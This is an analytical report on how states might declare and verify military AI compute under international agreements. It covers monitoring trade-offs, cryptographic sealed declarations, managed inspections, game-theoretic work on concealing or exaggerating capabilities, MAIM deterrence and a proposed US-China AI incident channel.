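Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement is worth compared with having none, G is what success would gain the cheat compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, the other state needs a detection chance of at least 33 percent when λ is 10 percent, and at least about 88 percent when λ is 20 percent. Other states would therefore have to watch a military more closely if it could turn new chips into a decisive advantage more quickly.

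Openness makes cheating more likely to be detected, but it may also help the other side in a war. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did not help the other side, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

They find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him personally, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to that office even after suspending the programs, and American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

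Officials can also use security as an excuse. In the 1980s, according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed missile inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A ministry that refuses to declare its chips might likewise fear its own auditors more than a foreign enemy.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this research to AI. He draws on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely industry and the armed forces use it. Missile silos are distinctive and fairly isolated, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets.

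Daley places large AI data centers between these cases. They are conspicuous, but the same chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor who checked the size of one training run might also learn how quickly the state could mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work.

He argues that better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder. Software that combines official declarations with satellite images, hiring records and chip purchases would catch more cheating but also uncover more secrets. A state that feared this would release less data. Its rivals would then have more doubts and demand more access. States would also have to consider what future software might find in the data they hand over today.

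The warning is plausible, but the history is mixed. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making possible the first Soviet-American limits on strategic missiles. In negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. Better technology later helped, because American officials devised a sensor for a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

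### Legal limits on sharing secrets with other governments

American officials may not give classified information to a foreign government without explicit authorization, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* explains. An interagency committee can grant exceptions, even for rivals. Between 2007 and 2011, the Missile Defense Agency requested three exceptions so that Russians could observe missile defense tests. The committee allowed officials to share classified information with the visitors orally and visually under controlled conditions, and Russians attended two of the tests. As of 2016, the agency had not requested an exception for China.

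The parties to an AI agreement could arrange permission in advance to declare an annual figure. Answering reviewers' follow-up questions would be harder, since officials might need a new exception for each one. The total can also be secret even if its parts are public. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. Under such a rule, a ministry could classify the sum of its published chip contracts.

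### Seven forms of declaration

| Form | What other states learn | What stays hidden | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total of military chips | Size and growth of the program | Sites and uses | Ready, though others can't easily check that it is complete |
| Range | Rough size | Growth within the range | Ready, with the same weakness |
| Number of sites | Whether their own list of sites is complete | Size and use of each site | Ready |
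| Statement that no training run exceeded a threshold | One fact about the period | Smaller runs and all other work | A ministry can make the statement now, but not prove it without revealing secrets |
| Sealed declaration | Nothing at first, then selected entries | Everything still sealed | The cryptography is ready |
| Managed access | Chips and cables in agreed places | Code, model weights and other rooms | Ready for counting chips, but not for the strictest audits |
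| Chips that attest to their use | Agreed facts about location or work | The rest of the work | Needs years of development |

### Totals and ranges

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the idea of tracking how much compute each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. The simplest version would track only a national total.

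Suppose the armed forces of Tarvonia, the invented state that makes its own chips, declare 100,000 chips one year and 160,000 the next. Satellite images from between the two declarations show one new military data center and no changes at the others. A rival can infer from the difference that the new site has about 60,000 chips.

The rival could have roughly estimated the number of chips without the declaration. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 78 megawatts, and an analyst might judge from its cooling equipment that it held between 45,000 and 80,000 chips. The declared total narrows that estimate and confirms that the building contains AI chips rather than other computers. But the total could also mislead the rival, because if Tarvonia had scrapped 20,000 old chips that year, the new site would have 80,000 chips rather than 60,000.

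Tarvonia could instead report "100,000 to 200,000 chips" in both years. That would hide the size of the new site, but also the 60 percent growth that other governments wanted to be warned about. If the ranges were only 25,000 chips wide, Tarvonia would report 100,000 to 125,000 and then 150,000 to 175,000. Its rivals would know that the program had grown by 25,000 to 75,000 chips, which would again give them a fair idea of the site's size.

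Wide ranges also give uneven warning. A program could grow from 105,000 to 195,000 chips without leaving its range, while an increase from 195,000 to 205,000 would move it into the next range and look like a big change.

Tarvonia wants to hide the size of its new site, but that size is the same number as the growth others want to know about, so no form of report can reveal the growth without revealing the size. If Tarvonia had opened five sites that year, its total would have revealed the growth but not how many chips went to each site. Reporting a total therefore protects a large program spread over many sites much better than a small one.

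As a compromise, each state could give exact figures to a neutral secretariat, which would tell the others only if a military program grew by more than, say, half in a year. Tarvonia's rivals would then know that it had added more than 50,000 chips, but not how many more. Coe and Vaynman think such a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether. In practice, both sides would have to trust that it was impartial and secure, and they have reason to worry because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

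Another option is to delay the declaration. Tarvonia might be willing to publish an exact total two years late, when its rivals would have studied the new site anyway. But 60,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and stay 40 percent busy, can do almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so the warning could easily arrive after a model had been trained.

### Site counts and statements about training runs

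A count of military AI sites would show a rival how well its intelligence services had done. If they had found six sites and Tarvonia declared eight, they would know to look for two more, whereas if it declared six, they could probably stop searching. Otherwise, the count seems to give away very little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects intelligence agencies to know already where the large data centers are. The count also gives no warning when a state doubles the size of an existing site.

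A statement that no training run exceeded a threshold would be closer to what many proposed agreements are meant to control. A chip total helps verify that statement only if the threshold is very high. At the same speed and utilization, 160,000 chips can perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. They could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in six months, so the total cannot rule out that Tarvonia did one.

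Tarvonia would have to account for how it used the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data center could keep a register of its work, let a verifier check it, and then show that too little unaccounted-for time was left for a forbidden run. If the threshold were 10²⁷ operations, a forbidden run would take about half of Tarvonia's chip-hours for the year, so Tarvonia would have to account for slightly more than half. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, it would have to account for about 95 percent.

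The verifier would check parts of the register by rerunning the work in a data center both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" even for unclassified work. For classified work, a military would also have to hand over secret code and data.

Power meters are less intrusive but leave room for covert work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a verifier can rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it needs. But a cheat can choose the number format and data for covert work, and a meter cannot reveal those choices. Choices that use less energy per operation let the cheat fit more covert work into the same unexplained power.

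Regular statements would also reveal when a state does large runs. If Tarvonia said every quarter that it had done no large run, and then one quarter said nothing, other states would guess that it had done one. Daley similarly argues that aggregate reports could reveal over time how often a laboratory runs experiments.

### Sealed declarations

A state can also hand over a complete declaration immediately but keep it unreadable until later. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a system, designed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, which could have become a list of targets if the talks failed.

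The system relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string (256 bits, for example). In practice, nobody can recover the text from the string or find a second text that gives the same string. The state publishes the string and keeps the text secret. When it reveals the text years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the state has not changed the text.

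If the state hashed only its chip total, a rival could discover the total by hashing every number up to a million and looking for a match. The state prevents this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. It also includes a random number from the other side, which proves that it prepared the declaration after receiving that number.

Philippe and his colleagues laid a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, roughly a mile apart. Every point gets its own sealed entry, even if nothing is there. The state hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single string for the whole country. To open one entry later, the state reveals that entry and the 18 strings others need to recalculate the final string, which tells them nothing about any other point.

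If a rival suspects that a site is missing from the state's sealed list, it gives the site's coordinates, and the state must prove whether the list includes that location. If it does, inspectors wait for their scheduled visit. Otherwise, they make a special inspection. The state cannot add the site after the rival asks about it, so it has good reason to submit a complete list at the start.

Tarvonia could seal a list of its military data centers every year and open the older entries as the sites became known. It could also link each year's list to the one before, so that it could not later disown any of them. But a sealed list gives rivals no warning, because they can't tell from the string whether it represents 100,000 chips or a million. The list could also be false, and inspectors would discover this only if they visited the right place.

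The system also suits missiles better than chips. North Korea would have kept its weapons where they were, and satellites could have watched for movements between sites. But chips fit into ordinary trucks, and a training run may last only a few months, so inspectors might arrive too late to learn what the chips had done. Each challenge would also require Tarvonia to reveal whether the building was on its military list, so an agreement would probably have to limit the number of challenges.

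Getting governments to prepare an honest list at all is harder than the cryptography. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, observed that most states were reluctant to declare even their total stocks of warheads. The cryptography relies on hash functions, which already protect ordinary internet traffic, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) has since translated treaty rules into a more formal cryptographic system.

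### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only the largest data centers and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment. At a military site, the hosts could also turn off screens, cover labels and take inspectors directly to the chosen racks.

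The inspectors would learn where the building was, what type of chips it had and roughly how many. They would not see any code or model weights. A ministry could reduce the remaining risk by keeping its AI chips away from other secrets, since the danger of an inspection depends largely on what else is in the building.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an assessment by Miles Brundage and colleagues that the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would include short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Managed access is therefore ready for counting a cooperative state's chips, but much less ready for detecting violations by a state determined to hide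 them.

Inspectors would also find it hard to learn what a military model could do. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement can predict whether an AI system will cause harm.

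### Chips that attest to their use

In principle, chips could report on themselves without visitors. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their approximate location by how quickly they answer messages from servers around the world. A signal travels at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server gets a chip's answer within a millisecond of sending its message, the chip must be within 150 kilometers. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the location.

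A secure processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the work the state had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that features built into the chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But a state would have to trust the supplier.

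Defense ministries would worry most about that risk, because the device would sit next to chips that process their secrets. Daley argues that the inspected state should be able to check what such a system collects, keeps and sends. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

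### What do compute totals say about capability?

A declared total sets an upper limit on the size of a training run, much as a site's power supply does. Other governments can also treat a sudden increase as a reason to ask questions. Daley defends compute monitoring on these grounds, as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability.

A total is much less informative about what a military's models can do. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, Tarvonia would gain more from a year of algorithmic progress on its original 100,000 chips than from buying 60,000 more. It could also improve its results without a new training run by giving a finished model more time to reason about each problem.

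Research into better methods is even harder to detect from a total. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such research needs relatively few chips. A military that adapts a company's model may also have an excellent system with very little compute of its own, while another with far more chips may use most of them to answer routine questions from staff.

The declared total may also be false. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed facility with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, so a cautious rival would have to assume that Tarvonia, which declared 160,000 chips, might have 260,000.

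### Would either military accept it?

Daley thinks the United States and China might accept limited monitoring if each expected the other to keep developing AI and valued being warned more than being able to surprise the other. A government that believed its lead would become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

A declaration would also reveal more new information about China than about the United States. American budget documents already show a good deal about the Pentagon's plans for AI data centers, so declaring a wide range would add little. China publishes much less, so an accurate figure could expose a weakness, much as inspections would have exposed Britain's empty stores. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States believed during the Cold War that its openness put it at a disadvantage and favored cooperative monitoring, while the more closed Soviet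 Union resisted it. The United States and China could well divide the same way.

Opponents of an AI agreement in either capital could also demand more certainty than any monitor can provide. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could cite the possibility of 100,000 hidden chips in the same way.

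But an agreement does not have to give perfect information about military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman argue that stricter terms might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept, and that imperfect monitoring may be enough. An AI agreement could similarly require detailed reports on commercial data centers, while each government would privately give the other only a wide range for its total number of military chips. Both militaries might accept that if relations improved, but neither is likely to accept exact totals or foreign inspectors at its classified sites in the next few years.

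## When do states reveal, hide or exaggerate military capabilities?

A declared military chip total, even one given as a wide range, is useful to another government only if that government believes it. The declaring ministry knows the true number and its rival does not, and the ministry may gain by misleading the rival. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain wars, and their work gives some idea of when a government will tell the truth about its strength.

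### Why an unchecked claim carries little weight

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that agree on who would win should prefer a settlement close to the expected outcome over fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that governments sometimes fight anyway, partly because leaders know things about their forces and their willingness to fight that others do not, and have reasons to misstate them. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter an attack, or hide its strength so that a rival cannot prepare for it.

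In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to demand from another without knowing how ready the other is to fight. The second state can make an announcement first, but if making it has no downside for that state, it doesn't change the demand. If tough announcements led to smaller demands, every state would make them, including those that would never fight.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has a powerful secret AI program, and the rival then announces that it has one. If a rival without a program would certainly have said the same, the chance is still 30 percent. If such a rival would have dared to say it only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to

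0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68 percent.

Even sincere warnings can be dismissed as bluffs. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

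A signal is informative if a weaker or less determined state would lose too much by sending it. Fearon's examples include mobilizing troops, building weapons and making public promises that would embarrass a leader who broke them. Some of these signals make war more likely. He also allows that words alone can be credible when states deal with each other often enough to build a reputation, which favors annual reports. *War Is in the Error Term* replies that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, so they cannot predict which disputes will end in war.

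Sometimes a state cannot prove a true claim about its military strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's unsupported claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

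### The cost of revealing a secret

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an adversary knows which weakness they exploit. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy learns about it. A secret way into a missile's control software cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, but it becomes useless if the adversary finds out and repairs the software.

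A simple calculation shows what a government has to weigh. Suppose a war would cost a state 40, in any unit, and a secret capability would recover 10 of that if the rival did not know about it. Once the rival had adapted, the capability would recover only 4. If the chance of war is 30 percent, concealment has an expected cost of

0.3 × (40 − 10) = 9.

Revealing the capability raises the losses from a war to 36, so the expected loss becomes 36 times the new chance of war. It is below 9 only if that chance falls below 25 percent. The state therefore gains by revealing its secret only if doing so removes more than a sixth of the risk of war.

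How far the chance of war must fall for the claim to reduce the expected loss depends on how much of the capability survives the rival's response. If the rival could counter it completely, the chance would have to fall below 22.5 percent. If the capability still recovered 9, a chance below 29 percent would be enough. The worst outcome is a claim that fails to deter the rival but makes it search for the weakness. The chance of war then stays at 30 percent, the capability loses most of its value, and the expected loss rises to 10.8.

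According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2019/20), a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace what it loses or if the adversary would struggle to respond. Both conditions leave the state with more after it reveals the secret.

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) that in the 1960s this tracking gave the United States a rare form of warning about Soviet preparations for a major war. American officials kept it secret because they thought the Soviet navy could counter it fairly easily. The spy John Walker and his accomplices revealed it to the Soviets. Soviet designers then built longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay near home under the protection of other forces.

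By the 1980s the United States had regained part of this ability, and its admirals discussed it in Congress. They believed that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, whatever it knew. One former official said they wanted to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial power and convince them that they could not match it. Long thinks this was fairly effective. Its effect is hard to separate from the Soviet Union's many other reasons for giving up the competition, but the contrast between the two periods fits the theory well.

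Two smaller cases from the 1980s also fit this pattern. East German intelligence described an American program called CANOPY WING, meant to disrupt Soviet military command. The United States did not reveal the program, probably because it had no substitute for it and the Soviet Union could repair the weaknesses it exploited. But in 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

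A state that reveals a capability in a crisis may gain only a couple of years, because its rival can back down, fix the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute. Long therefore sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when doing so can influence what a rival spends its money on. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a rival that only partly understands a new capability may spend resources on countermeasures to it.

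A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft existed while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach but warns that appearances can mislead even specialists. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles out of sight inside the hull.

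### Why a weak state may prefer ambiguity

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows why a state's silence about its weapons need not imply weakness, even though a strong state could prove its strength. In the paper's model, a large power decides whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Doves never attack an unarmed state, and hawks attack whether or not it is armed. Opportunists attack if they know the small state is unarmed, but a normal, armed state deters them.

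An armed state that invites inspectors to prove it has weapons may provoke an attack, because a large power might conclude that only a reckless government, one that might pass weapons to terrorists, would advertise them. Armed and unarmed states may therefore both refuse inspections, in which case a refusal doesn't show whether a state is armed.

Inspections can even encourage a small state to arm. Suppose the large power has a 50 percent chance of being a dove, a 40 percent chance of being an opportunist and a 10 percent chance of being a hawk. An attack lowers the small state's payoff by 40, or by 30 if it has weapons. A weapons program always succeeds and lowers its payoff by 5. The table is based on the assumption that, without inspections, doubt about the small state's weapons deters half of the opportunists.

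| | Expected loss if unarmed | Expected loss if armed | Saving from weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inspections | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 17 |
| Without inspections | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 3 |

A weapons program is worth its cost to the small state only if there are inspections, because inspections would expose the state if it stayed unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find that hawks and doves both prefer ambiguity, since they would rather the small state had no weapons and their decisions do not depend on whether it has them. Only opportunists want to know whether the state is armed. The drawback of ambiguity is that some opportunists will attack a state that turns out to be armed.

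This is a serious argument for exempting military AI from a reporting agreement. If every state may leave it out, a state with no military program submits the same kind of report as a state with a large one, and has less reason to build a program just to avoid looking weak. But the model leaves out benefits such as prestige, and armed forces want AI for everyday intelligence and logistics as well as for deterrence. Ambiguity would probably do little to restrain them, and even less between the United States and China, since each already knows the other has a large AI industry.

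### Soviet missile claims, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then spoke as if such missiles were in mass production. In November 1959 he said a single factory had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, but his forces had only a handful of launch pads for missiles that could reach the United States.

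Fearon's model implies that Washington should have ignored these statements, since a leader with four missiles had as much reason to make them as a leader with 400. But many Americans took them seriously. Intelligence estimates in 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor.

Sputnik explains part of this. Only a country with a powerful rocket could have launched it, so it proved that the Soviet Union could build one. It also made Khrushchev's numbers sound plausible, although it didn't show how many rockets the Soviet Union had built. American officials also feared underestimating the threat more than overestimating it, and some wanted a larger budget for their own missiles.

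Khrushchev's exaggeration lasted until the United States could count Soviet missile launchers. The first successful American spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. That October, a senior Pentagon official publicly described American superiority. Khrushchev's claims had given him some leverage in the dispute over Berlin, but he did not get Western troops out of the city. The claims had also helped to justify a large American missile program, and by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in the weapons it had boasted about.

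### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Baliga and Sjöström cite research, based on captured records and interviews, that found Saddam Hussein told his inner circle the weapons were gone. When someone proposed proving this to the outside world, he refused because he believed proof would encourage his enemies to attack.

Saddam had to consider more than one enemy. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had worried about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a similar situation, in which one adversary would attack a weak country and another would strike first at a country that was becoming strong. In this model, whether ambiguity is sensible depends on how aggressive each adversary is and how good its intelligence is. Uncertainty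 about Iraq's capabilities may have helped to deter Iran, but it also made it easier for the United States to argue for an invasion.

In December 2002 Iraq told the UN, in a declaration of about 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons. This was essentially true, but Iraq would have said the same if it had them. It had destroyed much of its stock in secret in 1991 and lacked the records to prove it. After the invasion of March 2003, American searchers found no stockpiles.

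Some historians doubt that the ambiguity was deliberate. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which uses Iraqi records, describes leaders who tried to cooperate but feared the consequences of admitting past violations and could not fully control their own officials. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that Iraq was protecting Saddam's personal security. These motives could have operated together. Any of them would have led Iraq to give a reviewer the same incomplete answers, so evasiveness is weak evidence of a hidden program.

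### Cyber tools, test scores and claims of leadership

A previously unknown flaw in a rival's software is close to the extreme case in which Green and Long expect a state to keep a capability secret permanently, because the rival may be able to fix the flaw with a few lines of code. An AI model that finds such flaws is easier to reveal. Velmora could show its rival one flaw that its military model had found, and it would lose the use of that flaw but keep the model. The rival would then know that Velmora had found one flaw, but not whether a model or a team of human experts had found it, or whether the model could find hundreds.

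Velmora could also publish test results, but these are easy to stage. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

A developer that reported only the best attempt would make the model look far more reliable than it is. The developer could also train the model on the test questions, or test a different version from the one it uses. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, but the ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Outsiders noticed because they could compare that version with the one Meta had released, a comparison they could not make with a classified model.

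Official claims of leadership are even harder to check. Donald Trump told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Xi Jinping's New Year address for 2026 praised Chinese AI models and progress in domestic chips. Neither leader gave a testable measure, and both were also speaking to investors and their own citizens. Trump's claim is consistent with the evidence on who owns the world's AI chips, but he would have had reason to make it even if that evidence had favored China.

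### Would a claimed lead bring deterrence or sabotage?

A government that claims a lead in AI may hope its rival will give up, as American admirals hoped the Soviet navy would. The rival may instead spend more, as the United States did after Sputnik, or try to destroy the leading project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on that last possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* concerns AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to use such AI to gain dominance, and that fear of sabotage would deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage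 could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers.

Deterrence over superintelligence requires each state to know roughly how far the others have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably would not. Chips and data centers are fairly visible, but better algorithms are not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to build than leading American ones. A state might also see a rival buying chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Progress could also be too fast, and spread over too many laboratories, for intelligence agencies to follow.

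Under MAIM, states would also have a reason to report dishonestly. A state that admitted to being close to superintelligence would risk sabotage, so AI Frontiers expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. Governments could still boast in general terms about their AI industries, but they would have good reason to leave their most advanced project out of a declaration.

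Even an honest and fully credible report could make matters worse. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state about to become stronger cannot commit to not exploiting its strength later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year, each values next year's benefits 90 percent as much as this year's, and a war would do the weaker state harm worth 100. The winner would receive benefits worth 1,000 in total.

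- If the weaker state fights now, with a 50 percent chance of winning, it can expect 500 − 100 = 400.
- If it waits a year and its chance falls to 20 percent, a war would then bring it only 200 − 100 = 100, worth 90 today. The stronger state would offer it no more than that.

Even if the stronger state gave up the whole 100 this year, the weaker one would get only 190 by waiting, so it would fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem a greater danger than private information. In such a case, if a declaration proved that one side was about to move far ahead, the other would learn that it had little time left to act.

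In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that superpowers would not stay passive anyway, and that the right measures could turn their impulse toward sabotage into stable deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which AI systems might eventually help carry out. Inspections would make reports easier to check, but a state would first have to admit inspectors from governments that were openly planning to attack the site.

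*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, propose making a rival's lead less frightening instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making the AI ecosystem more resilient, modeled on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. States that expected to survive falling behind would have less reason to attack the leader, so the leader would risk less by reporting accurately.

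### Which errors should reviewers expect?

Whether a state is likely to understate or overstate its capabilities depends on how it expects others to respond to its report. States will tend to understate their chips, training runs and most advanced models if the agreement limits compute or if rivals might sabotage the leader, and to overstate them if they fear that rivals will exploit their weakness. Understatement is probably more common in confidential declarations between major powers, because a government that wants to look strong can boast in a speech without giving inspectors a number to check.

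An agreement can also create a temporary reason to exaggerate. Suppose it caps each state's military chips at 50% above the total that state first declares. If Velmora has 40,000 chips, an accurate declaration would let it grow to 60,000, but declaring 60,000 would let it grow to 90,000. Reviewers should therefore suspect that the first report is too high and that later ones are too low.

Some reporting errors will be unintentional. Green and Long point out that the United States divides its most sensitive programs among small groups of cleared officials, and that very few people know about all of them. In classified war games, participants may have to trust that a capability exists without learning what it is. An official who compiles a national AI report could unknowingly leave out such a program.

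Reviewers should choose evidence that would be expensive to fake in the direction they suspect. Some kinds are much harder to fake in one direction than in the other:

| Evidence | Looking stronger than you are | Looking weaker than you are |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's statement | Almost free | Almost free |
| Test score from the state itself | Cheap: report the best of many attempts | Cheap: use a poor test |
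| New problems that a model solves in front of observers | Hard without the ability, if observers can rule out human help | Cheap: make the model fail |
| Heat from a data center | Fairly cheap: run electric heaters | Hard at large sites |
| Chips that inspectors count in a building | Expensive: the chips must be there | Cheap: keep others elsewhere |
| Chipmakers' sales records | Expensive: someone must buy the chips | Hard, unless the state smuggles chips or makes its own |

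Faking the heat of a large data center can cost far less than buying its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a state could produce the same heat with simple heaters for about $57 million a year in electricity, plus the cost of the building and cooling equipment. The real chips would cost about $3.5 billion at the price of the hardware in Colossus. Satellite images of cooling towers are therefore weak evidence that a state has the chips it claims, but good evidence against a state that claims to have no large data center.

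To check whether a state has overstated how many chips it has, inspectors could ask to see the chips and count them at all its declared sites on the same day, so that the state could not move one batch from building to building. A count at the declared sites would be almost useless for finding chips the state has not declared. Reviewers would do better to look for unexplained heat and compare the declared total with the chipmakers' sales records.

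## Would a state report an accident in a classified AI program?

An accident may already be harming people in another country when a government reports it, whereas the chips a government declares may never harm anyone. Reporting the accident can benefit the government that does so, because the other government may be able to limit the damage and is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But if the accident happened in a classified program, the report could reveal that program.

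### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese leaders discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. When officials met in Geneva the next year, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. The idea came up again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

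*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Within a week, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing was willing to keep talking through the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for AI governance, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

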